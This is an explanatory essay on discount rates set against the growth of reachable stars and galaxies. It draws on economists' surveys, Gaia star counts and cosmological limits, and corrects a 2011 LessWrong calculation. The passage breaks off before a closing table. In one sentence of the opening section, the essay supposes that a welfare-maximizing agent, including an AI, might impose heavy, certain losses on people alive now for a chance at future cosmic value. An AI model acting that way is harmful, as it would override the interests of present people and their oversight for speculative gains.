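# Does exponential discounting outweigh the growth of reachable cosmic resources?

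## What a discount rate does to future welfare

Discounting means counting a cost or benefit for less the later it comes. Economists routinely discount money, and many also discount welfare itself (how well people's lives go) at a lower rate. If the rate is constant, a year's weight shrinks exponentially with its distance in the future. At any positive rate in common use, a year ten thousand years from now has almost no weight.

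A civilization's resources may grow while the discount weights fall. This growth could be exponential while the civilization's industry is still expanding. Later, once it spreads through space at a steady speed, the volume within its reach grows as the cube of time. Whether this growth outweighs discounting depends on the discount rate and the period, and has to be calculated. Even if discounting makes the far future count for almost nothing, the value left in the next few centuries might be large enough to lead an agent that maximizes welfare, including an AI, to impose heavy and certain losses on people alive now for a chance at it.

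### The weight of a later year

The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. Welfare t years from now gets the weight e^(−δt), which economists call the discount factor. This weight halves every ln 2/δ years, or about 0.693/δ.

Under exponential discounting, a constant stream of welfare that lasts forever has a finite value, because the weights e^(−δt) add up to 1/δ over all future time. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the status quo stream, in which today's yearly welfare continues forever, is worth 100 times this year's welfare.

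| δ per year | Half-life of the weight | Value of the status quo stream, in years of today's welfare | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 69 years | 100 | 0.37 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 5% | 14 years | 20 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |
| 7% | 10 years | 14 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

The discount factor at year T, e^(−δT), is also the share of a constant stream's total discounted value that comes after T. A stream of one unit per year is worth 1/δ in total, and the part after T is worth e^(−δT)/δ. At a 5% discount rate, everything after the first century makes up 0.7% of the total, compared with 90% at a rate of 0.1%.

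In *Caring about the Distant Future*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2007) tabulated how many future benefits it takes to equal one present benefit. Over 500 years, it takes about 145 at a discount rate of 1% and more than 39 billion at 5%. Cowen compounds once a year; continuous compounding, e^(δt), gives a slightly higher figure at 1% and about 72 billion at 5%. Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving is the usual starting point for the modern theory, wrote that the earth will cool and everything on it will die, but "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, contrast this remark with Ramsey's better-known view that δ should ideally be zero.

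### Three things people call discounting

Pure time preference is the simplest of them. If two lives are equally good and equally certain to happen, but one is lived a century after the other, a positive δ gives the later life less weight solely because of its date.

Growing wealth supplies a different reason, and this one applies to goods. An extra $100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so if people in a hundred years are richer, an extra $100 then will add less welfare than it would now. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, set out the standard version. Total welfare is the sum over time of e^(−δt)U(C), where C is consumption per person and U is the welfare it produces. The usual form for U makes the welfare from one more unit of consumption proportional to C^(−η). The number η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value: at η = 1,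 someone with twice the consumption gets half the benefit from an extra dollar. If consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, the benefit of an extra unit falls at ηg a year. Multiply by the discount factor and the two declines add up, which gives the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the rate for discounting goods. Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists, whose median answers were 0.5% for δ, 1 for η and 1.6% for g. These make r about 2.1%, three quarters of which comes from growth. In Ramsey's rule, g is the growth of consumption per person, which can differ widely from the growth of a civilization's total resources. If population grows as fast as resources, resources can multiply a thousandfold while consumption per person stays flat, and the wealth effect is then zero.

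The risk of extinction is another reason to discount future welfare. A benefit in the year 2500 has no value if nobody is alive to receive it. If the yearly chance of extinction is a constant h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). A future year then gets the weight e^(−(δ+h)t), the same as if the discount rate δ were raised by h. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines which risks should count for whom. A purely selfish person discounts by the risk of their own death plus the risk of human extinction, and has no reason to distinguish between them. A family line that replaces its dead with births keeps its numbers steady, so of these two risks, only extinction enters its discount rate.

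Although the mathematics is the same, a hazard rate is an estimate about the world, and new evidence can correct it. It also has a narrower use than δ. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that the discount rate should include only background risk, which is the risk that the decision at hand does not affect. If an action changes the chance of extinction, the decision-maker has to count the resulting gain or loss of welfare in full, as an effect of the action.

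### Why a market return is not a pure time preference rate

Rates of 5 to 7% a year mostly come from financial markets, and they have official standing. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) recounts that when the first Trump administration recalculated the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more ton of emissions, using a 7% rate instead of 3% cut the estimate by a factor of seven. It would be a mistake to use such a rate for δ, because a market return also reflects other things.

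The economist Timothy Brennan, in a 1995 article for the magazine Resources, lists four ingredients of a discount rate: the level of economic activity, inflation, risk and pure time preference. Capital is productive, so a dollar invested today becomes more than a dollar later. That alone makes a future dollar worth less than a present one, even to an investor with no impatience. But as Cowen observes, nobody can invest a unit of well-being and collect it later with interest.

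People can invest resources and have more of them later. But a comparison of discounting with growth already counts that increase on the growth side. Using a market return as δ therefore discounts future welfare for the same growth that is supposed to make the future valuable.

DICE, the climate-economy model that William Nordhaus began developing around 1990, shows how far the discount rate on goods can exceed the rate of pure time preference. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) set pure time preference at only 1.0% a year, with η at 1.5, even though they choose their parameters to match observed interest rates and returns on capital. The resulting discount rate on goods averages 3.9% a year from 2020 to 2100, and nearly three quarters of that comes from rising consumption. Their 1.0% is only weak evidence of how much people discount welfare,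 since a lower δ with a higher η could match the same returns.

Risk accounts for much of the rest. Investors demand extra return for holding shares, which can crash, and a safe asset pays far less. Drupp and colleagues cite average real (after-inflation) returns across the world from 1900 to 2016 of about 0.8% a year on short-term government bills and 1.8% on bonds. *Uncertain growth and the value of the future* (Masoliver, Montero and colleagues, 2018) uses interest rates and inflation for fourteen countries over periods of 87 to 318 years. Real rates were negative about a quarter of the time, and even in the nine countries with the most stable history they averaged only 2.7%. If the safe return is around 2% and some of that reflects growth, δ accounts for only the small remainder.

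Growiec and Prettner report that macroeconomic models typically use discount rates of around 5% a year, and that laboratory experiments on individuals give a mean of about 33%. These figures describe how impatient people are about their own consumption, usually over short periods. A decision-maker could set δ to either figure when weighing the welfare of whole generations, but that rate would be unusually high by the standards of the economists who advise on that question.

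### The rates economists use

The best-known disagreement is over climate policy. The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, used a rate of 1.4% on goods. Its δ of 0.1% was entirely an allowance for human extinction, and implies about a one in ten chance of extinction per century. Nordhaus argued at various times for rates on goods between 4% and 6%. Masoliver and colleagues calculate that a benefit a hundred years away keeps 25% of its value at Stern's rate, 2% at 4%, and 0.3% at 6%.

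In 2014 Drupp and colleagues surveyed 627 economists who had published on discounting, and 180 of them gave a figure for pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, and 38% of the answers lay between zero and 0.1%. The median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the highest 8%. Drupp and colleagues read this as evidence against the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's claim of a broad consensus for a rate at or near zero. The economists agreed more about the discount rate for goods. The median recommended rate was 2%, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. Many of them evidently did not derive their recommendation from the Ramsey rule, since applying the rule to each expert's own answers gave a mean of 3.5%, compared with a mean recommendation of 2.3%.

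Nesje and colleagues later put the same questions to philosophers. Of the 46 they found with relevant publications, only 14 gave a number for δ. The median was 0.075%, well below the economists' 0.5%, though the philosophers' median rate on goods was slightly higher than the economists', at 2.4%. The sample is very small, and the economists' figures still come from the 2014 answers. In *The Discounting Premium Puzzle*, Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022) surveyed economists more recently, but asked instead whether to adjust the rate to the riskiness of each project. Three quarters said yes.

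| Source | Pure time preference (δ) | Half-life of the weight on welfare | Discount rate on goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 693 years | 1.4% |
| DICE, 2016 version | 1.5% | 46 years | 4.2% (average, 2020–2100) |
| DICE, Barrage and Nordhaus working paper | 1.0% | 69 years | 3.9% (average, 2020–2100) |
| Median economist, Drupp and colleagues | 0.5% | 139 years | 2.0% |
| Median philosopher, Nesje and colleagues | 0.075% | 924 years | 2.4% |

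Published climate research tends to use higher rates of pure time preference than these experts recommend. Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, analyzed 14,152 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 446 papers and found that the rates cluster at 0%, 1%, 1.5% and 3%. Each additional percentage point lowers the median estimate by $66 per tonne of carbon. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) instead calibrates δ from the preferences of almost 80,000 people in 76 countries, on the grounds that economists are not representative of other people.

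Most discount rates that specialists propose for welfare fall between 0.1% and 1.5%, and 5% or 7% is a severe test. But the surveys asked about public projects with consequences more than a century away, so an economist who gave 0.5% for a dam or a carbon tax may never have considered what that rate implies for the next hundred thousand years.

### Why the rate is constant, and what it multiplies

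Exponential discounting at a constant rate is the standard form mainly because it keeps a decision-maker's plans consistent over time. The relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so a year's delay always multiplies the weight by e^(−δ), whether it comes next year or in five hundred years. Other forms lack this property. For example, an agent might count everything after the current year at half weight and also discount by 1% a year. Given a choice between 100 units of welfare in year 50 and 110 in year 51, the agent today prefers to wait, because the halving applies to both options and 110 × 0.99 is more than 100. When year 50 arrives, the halving applies only to the 110, which shrinks to about 54, so the agent takes the 100, reversing its plan without having learned anything new. Real people do behave rather like this, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge. *Dynamic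 choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) notes that a government planner who combines the preferences of citizens with different discount rates can also end up with inconsistent choices. Rates that decline over time or are uncertain complicate the analysis, but the constant rate is the natural case to work out first.

A discount rate determines how much weight a future year's welfare gets, but not how much welfare that year contains. The simplest way to estimate the amount is the linear welfare assumption, which holds that total welfare rises in proportion to resources. This is plausible if extra resources support more lives at the same standard of living, and much less plausible if they make a fixed number of people richer. Economists often assume that welfare scales with population. DICE, for instance, weights each period's consumption by the number of people who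 enjoy it.

Under the linear assumption, a civilization with N times today's resources produces N times today's welfare each year. At a discount rate of δ, a year of that welfare t years from now is worth N·e^(−δt) times as much as the present year's. To equal the present year's value, a year's welfare a thousand years from now has to be 2.7 times as large if δ is 0.1%, 22,000 times as large if δ is 1%, and about 5 × 10²¹ times as large if δ is 5%.

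## How fast stars and galaxies come within reach

A spacecraft moving at a tenth of the speed of light travels 100 light-years in a thousand years, and nearly 10,000 stars lie within that distance of the Sun. Weighing such gains against a falling discount factor requires knowing how many stars are within reach at each date. That number grows as the cube of time only during some periods.

### The cubic formula and the stars near the Sun

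If ships leave the Sun in every direction at speed v, after t years they have covered a sphere of radius vt. With an average of ρ stars in each cubic light-year, the number of stars within reach is

S(t) = (4/3)πρ(vt)³

where v is a fraction of light speed and t is in years. Doubling the time multiplies the count by eight, and so does doubling the speed.

The best values for ρ come from Gaia, a European satellite that mapped the positions of stars. *The Fifth Catalogue of Nearby Stars (CNS5)* (Golovin, Reffert and colleagues, 2022) lists 5,230 stars within 82 light-years of the Sun, or 0.0023 per cubic light-year. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), a study of how quickly a civilization could settle the universe, uses an older figure of 0.004, which is about 70% too high. With the Gaia value, the formula becomes S ≈ 0.0096(vt)³.

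| Years after launch | Stars at 1% of light speed | Stars at 10% | Stars at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9,600 | 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 9,600 | 9.6 million | 1.2 billion |

Other counts support this density. *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (2021) lists 339 systems within 33 light-years, which is also 0.0023 per cubic light-year, so the formula works about as well for systems as for individual stars. Golovin and colleagues estimate that 72% of the stars near the Sun are M dwarfs, dim red stars that each emit less than a tenth of the Sun's light. That share implies about 3,770 M dwarfs within 82 light-years, and *The Solar Neighborhood LVI* (2026) reports 3,896. The typical nearby star therefore emits far less power than the Sun, and a few bright stars supply most of the light.

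### Why the growth slows inside the Galaxy

The formula predicts 335,000 stars within 326 light-years, which is already too many. *Gaia Early Data Release 3* (2020) lists 331,312 objects within that distance, but about 9% of them probably lie farther away, which leaves about 301,000. Much of the shortfall is real, because the Milky Way is a disc and its stars thin out above and below the middle.

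From a sample of 671,600 evolved stars, *Structural Parameters of the Thin Disk Population from Evolved Stars* (2025) finds that the density of the main, thin disc drops by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 990 light-years of height. Call this height h. If the Sun sits in the middle of such a disc, and the density varies only with height, adding up the stars within a distance R gives

S(R) = 2πρh³[x² − 2 + 2(1 + x)e^(−x)], where x = R/h

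For small x this reduces to the cubic formula. For large x the x² term dominates, because the sphere is much taller than the disc and gains stars mainly at its edge within the disc. At 326 light-years the corrected formula gives 297,000 stars, close to the catalogue count. At 1,000 light-years it gives 6.8 million, about 70% of the cubic prediction, and the count is growing roughly as the 2.7th power of distance. By 5,000 light-years the exponent has fallen to 2.15 and the count is about 330 million, so the last entry in the table above is nearly four times too high.

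The thick disc, an older population of stars, makes the change slightly more gradual. *Determining the Scale Length and Height of the Milky Way's Thick Disc* (Tkachenko, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) puts its scale height at 0.64 kiloparsecs, or about 2,100 light-years, but the thick disc makes up only a small part of the local density.

Quadratic growth does not last long either. *Milky Way dynamics in light of Gaia* (2025) reports a fit in which the density of the thin disc also falls by a factor of e every 8,500 light-years outward from the Galaxy's center. Beyond about 10,000 light-years from the Sun, where the count of stars within reach is around 1.4 billion, ships meet denser regions heading inward and sparser ones heading outward. The disc is roughly 100,000 light-years across. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives crossing times of about 10 million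 years at 1% of light speed and a million years at 10%.

The number of stars in the Galaxy is uncertain by a factor of about two. One estimate divides the mass of the Galaxy's disc by the mass per star. *Generalized rotation curves of the Milky Way from the GAIA DR3 data-set* (2024) adopts disc masses that total 57 billion Suns. Lutsenko, Carraro and colleagues (2025), in *Counting mass with Gaia*, find a local density of stars and stellar remnants that comes to about half a solar mass for each star in Golovin's count. The division gives roughly 110 billion stars, excluding the central bulge. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, use 250 billion. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the Milky Way's total light at 100 billion times the Sun's. The average star in the Galaxy therefore emits between 0.4 and 1 times the Sun's power.

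### From the Galaxy to the affectable universe

Once ships have reached the whole Milky Way, the number of stars within reach almost stops growing until they arrive at Andromeda, the next large galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. A few small galaxies orbit nearby. Ships moving at a tenth of light speed would reach the far side of the Milky Way after about 750,000 years and Andromeda after 25 million. Ships slower than about 0.2% of light speed might never leave the Milky Way, since Ord gives that as the speed needed to escape its gravity from Earth's position.

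After that, the count grows irregularly over a long distance. Andromeda and the Milky Way belong to the Local Group of 55 galaxies, and the Virgo cluster, 50 million light-years away, adds about 1,000 more. Ord notes that cosmologists treat matter as evenly spread only above a scale of about 300 million light-years, where the count again grows as the cube of distance.

This second stretch of cubic growth starts from a far lower density of stars. *A Map of the Universe*, by Gott, Jurić and colleagues, estimates an average of 5 billion stars per cubic megaparsec, about 16 million times sparser than the Sun's neighborhood. At that density, a sphere with a radius of 300 million light-years holds about 10¹⁶ stars. Extending the local formula to such distances would overstate the number of stars by the same factor.

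Expansion of space eventually ends the growth. Cosmologists handle this with comoving distance, which is how far away a galaxy is today, leaving out any later expansion. If a(t) is the scale of space relative to its present scale, a ship that always moves at speed v past the galaxies around it covers a comoving distance of

χ = ∫ v dt / a(t)

and the volume within reach is (4/3)πχ³. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses these two equations to model self-replicating probes spreading between galaxies. For the first billion years a(t) stays near 1. A front moving at light speed is then only about 3% short of a billion light-years, and the volume about 10% short. Much later, under the standard model of cosmology, a(t) doubles every 12 billion years. Each further year of travel adds less comoving distance, and χ approaches a finite limit.

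Ord calculates this limit as 16.5 billion light-years for anything leaving Earth now at light speed. Gott and colleagues had earlier put it at 15.5 billion, using slightly different cosmological parameters. The region within Ord's limit, called the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Ships at any constant speed would reach half of the galaxies available to them within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. The number reached therefore grows by a factor of 1.8 between 30 and 60 billion years, compared with a factor of eight in a universe that did not expand.

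All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant or nearly so. Ord points out that if the acceleration stopped, the number of galaxies within reach might have no finite limit. If dark energy strengthened enough, it could tear galaxies apart.

| Stage of the curve | Distance at the end of the stage | Stars within reach | Years at 10% of light speed |
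|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly cubic, near the Sun | 1,000 light-years | 7 million | 10,000 |
| Nearly quadratic, in the disc | 10,000 light-years | 1.4 billion | 100,000 |
| Slowing, to the far side of the Galaxy | 75,000 light-years | 100–250 billion | 750,000 |
| Almost flat, until Andromeda | 2.5 million light-years | Little change until arrival | 25 million |
| Irregular, among groups and clusters | 300 million light-years | About 10¹⁶ | Over 3 billion |
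| Cubic again, then slowing to a limit | 1.65 billion light-years (16.5 billion at light speed) | 10¹⁸–10²⁰ (10²¹–10²³ at light speed) | Approached but never reached |

### How many galaxies a probe can reach

A real ship would have trouble holding a constant speed for billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg instead suppose that a launcher in the solar system accelerates each probe once, then lets it coast. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. They solve the equations of motion numerically for three launch speeds to find the farthest comoving distance each probe could reach. They then multiply the volume of a sphere with that radius by the average density of bright galaxies, based on an estimate of 170 billion in the observable universe.

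| Launch speed | Farthest distance, coasting | Galaxies reached, coasting | Share of the light-speed volume, coasting | Share at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 2% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 12% | 51% |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion | 65% | 97% |

The last column follows from the rule in Ord's paper that, at a constant speed v, the reachable distance is proportional to v, so the volume is proportional to v³. A blog post, *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), applies the same rule and concludes that a probe at 90% of light speed can reach 72% of the volume reachable at light speed. The 72% holds only at constant speed, and the post notes that the expansion of space would slow a probe over long distances. Raising the speed from 50% to 99% of light speed multiplies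 the number of reachable galaxies by eight at constant speed, and by 36 for probes that coast.

Stopping along the way recovers most of the loss. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half of light speed gets 86% farther if it halts every billion years and accelerates again, which gives it more than six times the volume. Ord's rule implies about 2.5 billion galaxies at half of light speed, over twenty times Armstrong and Sandberg's figure, mostly because it holds the speed constant. That accounts for a factor of about seven, and nearly all the rest comes from Ord's inclusion of fainter galaxies and slightly larger limit.

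### What could slow the curve

Launching late reduces the final total very little. Ord estimates that the affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. A delay of a million years puts 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, a delay of 100 million years about 2%, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. In his earlier book, *The precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that this proportion is what matters, however large the absolute loss sounds.

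The early part of the curve is much more sensitive to the launch date. If launch happens in year t₀, the local formula becomes (4/3)πρv³(t − t₀)³. Three hundred years from now, a civilization that launched in year 200 would have one eighth as many stars within reach as one that launched in year 100. Waiting can still help if it allows a faster ship. According to Sandberg, a ship that leaves d years later reaches a target at distance L sooner if d is less than L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂), where v₁ is the speed available now and v₂ is the speed available after the delay. For a star 10 light-years away, a ship that leaves 50 years late at 25% of light speed arrives ten years before one that left on time at 10%.

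Nobody knows what speed is practical, and recent papers mostly assume one. Kipping compares 10% of light speed with nearly 100%, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* uses 1% and 10%. The fastest designs that engineers have studied in detail are slower than Armstrong and Sandberg's probes. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) cites 12% of light speed for Project Daedalus, a fusion rocket, and 20% for Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to push tiny sails with lasers. A spacecraft as fast as New Horizons, the probe that passed Pluto, would need about 100,000 years to reach the nearest star. The star count is proportional to v³, so it is 72 times higher at 50% of light speed than at 12%.

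Stopping a probe is harder than launching it, because the probe must carry its brakes but can leave its launcher at home. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how heavy a probe must be to stop a 30-gram payload with a rocket. With a fission rocket, the probe must weigh 31 tonnes to stop from 50% of light speed and 32 million tonnes to stop from 80%. Fusion reduces the 80% figure to 14 tonnes, but stopping from 99% would take over a billion tonnes, so they assume antimatter for that speed. The 30-gram payload, which has to build an industry from local rock, is itself a bold guess, and their upper bound for its mass is 500 tonnes.

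Dust matters mostly on long trips. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) estimates that a craft one centimeter wide, flying to the nearest star at 20% of light speed, would absorb about 5,600 joules from dust, which about ten grams of shielding could handle. If a probe's path contains k fatal grains on average, its chance of survival is e^(−k), so it takes about e^k launches to get one probe through. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate k at about 3.4 for the longest trips at 99% of light speed and allow 40 probes per galaxy at that speed, but only two at 50% or 80%. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* suggests 100 to 1,000 probes per galaxy and 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and support systems for each tonne of payload. Even these numbers would increase the resources needed for expansion without changing the shape of the curve. Thin gas sets a firmer limit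 on speed. Sandberg calculates that at 87% of light speed, it would heat the front of a ship with 46 kilowatts per square meter.

A star's power also becomes usable only some time after a probe arrives. Sandberg allows about 40 years to put a new system's resources to work, including building a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors around the star. If every probe comes straight from the solar system, this shifts the whole curve by a single 40-year delay. If each settlement has to build up before sending ships to the next star, the delay recurs at every hop. With hops of 10 light-years at half of light speed, each hop takes 20 years of travel and 40 of building, which cuts the average speed to a third and the number of stars reached by a given date to 1/27 of what they would be without the wait. At 10% of light speed, the same wait reduces the number of stars to 36%. Armstrong and Sandberg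 describe a 1980 probe design that needed 500 years to copy itself, and that delay would reduce the number at 10% of light speed to 1/216. They avoid the problem by launching directly at almost every target, so that two or three generations of probes are enough to reach nearly every star.

The formula also counts every star inside the sphere as settled, but settlement may leave gaps. Kipping reviews models in which large regions stay empty because ships have a limited range or some colonies never start new ones. He leaves such effects out of his own model, partly because he thinks self-replicating machines would be less choosy about destinations than living settlers.

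## Cubic growth against a constant discount rate

Near the Sun, the number of stars within reach grows roughly as the cube of time, t³. Over longer distances, it never exceeds a fixed multiple of t³ because the density of stars is limited. A constant positive discount rate, however small, eventually shrinks any such quantity toward zero, but the total value accumulated before then can be very large.

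### Why any positive rate wins in the end

Suppose welfare grows as tⁿ, where n is any fixed number: 3 for a sphere of stars, 2 for a flat disc. The exponential e^(δt) equals the infinite sum 1 + δt + (δt)²/2! + (δt)³/3! + …, and for positive t every term is positive. The whole sum is therefore larger than the single term with the power n + 1:

e^(δt) > (δt)^(n+1)/(n+1)!

Dividing tⁿ by both sides gives

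tⁿe^(−δt) < (n+1)!/(δ^(n+1)·t)

The right-hand side falls toward zero as t grows, so discounted welfare does too. The argument holds for any n and any δ above zero.

A quantity proportional to tⁿ grows at a rate of n/t a year. For cubic growth, that is 3% in year 100, 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.03% in year 10,000, while the discount rate δ stays constant. Discounted welfare therefore rises while n/t is above δ, peaks at t = n/δ, and then falls.

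This can take a long time. With cubic growth and δ at 0.1%, discounted welfare per year rises for 3,000 years and does not fall back to its year-1 level until about year 31,000. With δ at 5%, it rises for 60 years and falls back to that level by about year 350.

### How large the total is and when it arrives

The total discounted value is the integral of tⁿe^(−δt) over all future time. Integrating by parts gives

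∫tⁿe^(−δt)dt = (n/δ)∫tⁿ⁻¹e^(−δt)dt

because the leftover term, −tⁿe^(−δt)/δ, is zero at both ends. Each repetition lowers the power by one and brings out another factor, until only ∫e^(−δt)dt = 1/δ remains. The result is

∫tⁿe^(−δt)dt = n!/δ^(n+1)

For cubic growth this is 6/δ⁴. Stopping the integral at year T instead gives the share of the total that has arrived by then:

1 − e^(−δT)[1 + δT + (δT)²/2 + (δT)³/6]

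Half the value arrives by about 3.67/δ years and 99% by about 10/δ.

| δ per year | Peak year | Half the value by | 99% by | Total value, compared with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,670 | 10,000 | 10,000 times |
| 1% | 300 | 367 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 5% | 60 | 73 | 201 | 1/625 |
| 7% | 43 | 52 | 144 | 1/2,400 |

A cubically growing stream's discounted value arrives much later than a constant stream's. At a discount rate of 1%, the first century contains 63% of the constant stream's value but only 1.9% of the cubic stream's.

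The last column of the table follows from the fourth power in 6/δ⁴. If δ falls to a tenth of its former value, each discount weight applies to a date ten times as far away. By then 1,000 times as many stars are within reach, and they count over a period ten times as long, so the total rises 10,000-fold. A constant stream rises only tenfold, from the longer period, so the relative gain is a thousandfold. The Stern Review uses a δ of 0.1% and the DICE working paper uses 1.0%. Climate economists treat that tenfold difference as a serious but ordinary disagreement, but here it changes the value of settling space by four orders of magnitude.

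The same integral applies when the exponential decay comes from a hazard rate, as in the settlement model in Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*.

### A calculation with its shares reversed

A much-criticized 2011 post on the forum LessWrong used this mathematics to argue that space settlement is irrelevant to anyone who discounts. PhilGoetz (2011), in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, imagines the Milky Way as a flat disc of 100 billion stars, 100,000 light-years across, with a density that falls in a straight line from the center to the edge. A civilization starts at the center and spreads at the speed of light. Each star it reaches yields welfare at a constant rate forever. After t years it has

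120t² − 0.0016t³

stars. PhilGoetz drops the second term, which makes the future look slightly better, though by less than 0.1% at the discount rate in the post. Future welfare loses half its value every ten years, so δ is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 6.9% a year.

PhilGoetz calculates a total of 6,006 units, of which 5,805 supposedly arrive in the first ten years, leaving 3.3% for the rest of time. The shares are the wrong way round. For growth as t², the integral up to year T is the difference between two values of the expression

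e^(−δt)(t²/δ + 2t/δ² + 2/δ³)

namely its value at t = 0 minus its value at t = T. At t = 0 the expression is 6,006, and at t = 10 it is 5,805. The first ten years therefore contribute the difference, about 200 units, or 3.3% of the total. The 5,805 units are what arrives afterward.

A commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly found this. They had already caught an algebraic error in the post's first version that made the share from the first ten years seem independent of the discount rate. PhilGoetz accepted that correction and rewrote the calculation, but the new version contains the reversal. Dreaded_Anomaly then evaluated the integral with the factor of 120 that PhilGoetz had left out, and got about 24,008 for the first ten years and 720,667 for all time. The ratio is again 3.3%.

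PhilGoetz replied that the result failed a sanity check because, with a halving time of ten years, half of the value should come in the first ten years. That would be right for a constant stream, but in this model the civilization has 12,000 stars in year 10 and 48,000 in year 20. The weight halves while the number of stars quadruples, so year 20 contributes twice as much as year 10. Dreaded_Anomaly reported getting the same answer from five programs and calculators. PhilGoetz suspected an error in one of them, Wolfram Alpha, but declined to investigate further "for a post with 3 votes", and the post still has the shares reversed.

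With the corrected numbers, half the value arrives by year 39 and 99% by year 121, so the post is still right that an agent with this discount rate would ignore everything after the first few centuries. The post's other case, in which minds run a hundred times faster, doesn't contain the error. Another commenter, gjm, complained that the post was a laborious way of showing that exponential decay outweighs polynomial growth. Manfred, also in the comments, gave a physical reason for the polynomial limit, which is that each region of space can produce only so much welfare and nothing travels faster than light.

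### What expansion is worth in the same model

PhilGoetz concludes that such an agent "need not even consider expansion beyond our planet". This does not follow, even under the post's own assumptions. The stream from a single star is worth 1/δ, or 14.4 units, while all the stars together are worth 720,667 units, about 50,000 times as much. Even the post's figure of 6,006 units, which omits the factor of 120, is over 400 times the value of one star's stream.

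Nearly all the value of expansion in this model comes within 121 years, and the agent only gets it by starting to expand now. It is therefore a mistake to infer that expansion has little value because the far future has little value. PhilGoetz's related claim, that the eventual extinction of a civilization confined to one planet would scarcely matter, is sounder. If extinction is a thousand years away, a 6.9% discount rate makes the loss of everything after it negligible.

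The commenter CuSithBell raised nearly this objection, asking whether an agent with the same goals that expanded anyway would not end up better off. PhilGoetz answered that expanding means giving up something else. That is true, but in the model the agent has only so much to give up. Sacrificing all the welfare from its home star forever would lose it 14.4 units. That loss would outweigh the expected gain from expanding only if the chance of success were below about one in 50,000 or the expansion started at least 156 years late.

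The ten-year halving time is doubtful. PhilGoetz took it from the average return on investment and defended it as the collective judgment of the world's investors, but a market return is not a pure time preference rate, as Steve_Rayhawk argued in the comments. paulfchristiano also noted there that if physics rules out permanent exponential growth, as the post assumes, it rules out permanent exponential interest rates too. An interest rate that followed cubic growth would be 3/t, falling to 1% after 300 years and 0.1% after 3,000. Discounting at that rate gives a weight proportional to 1/t³, which exactly cancels the growth in the number of stars. A constant rate would still outweigh cubic growth, but market returns give no reason to expect the rate to stay constant.

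### The same sum from the Sun's position

The figure of 50,000 depends heavily on treating the galaxy as flat. The formula 120t² puts 120 stars within one light-year of the starting point and 12,000 within ten. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, and only about ten stars are within ten light-years. The flat model overstates the number of stars reachable in the early years because it treats stars hundreds of light-years above or below the starting point as if they were next to it. This greatly inflates the total because a discount rate of 6.9% gives the early years most of the weight.

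To redo the sum from the Sun, consider one star at distance L. Ships moving at speed v reach it after L/v years, and from then on it yields one unit of welfare a year. Its stream is worth e^(−δL/v)/δ, which is e^(−δL/v) times the value of the Sun's own stream. With ρ stars in each cubic light-year, adding up all the stars gives

value of the other stars ÷ value of the Sun's stream = 8πρ(v/δ)³

v is a fraction of light speed, so v/δ is the distance in light-years that a ship covers in 1/δ years. The Sun's stream is the welfare its entire output would provide from the start, far more than the status quo stream.

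With the Gaia density of 0.0023, the ratio is about 0.058(v/δ)³. It is above 1, so that the other stars together add more than the Sun alone, whenever

δ < 0.39v

For ships at 10% of light speed, the threshold is a discount rate of 3.9% a year. At 1% of light speed it is 0.39%, and at 50% it is 19%. Sandberg's older density of 0.004 stars per cubic light-year would put the threshold at 0.46v rather than 0.39v, where v is the ship's speed as a fraction of light speed. More recent counts support the lower figure. The 2023 update of *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* lists 371 stars within 33 light-years, which gives 0.40v. *The Initial Mass Function Based on the Full-sky 20-pc Census* (2023) counts about 3,600 objects within 65 light-years, with four stars to every brown dwarf (an object too light to burn hydrogen as a star does). That implies roughly 2,900 stars, which also gives 0.40v.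 The threshold depends on the cube root of the density, so a density 70% higher would raise it by only a fifth.

The table gives the value of the other stars as a multiple of the Sun's stream.

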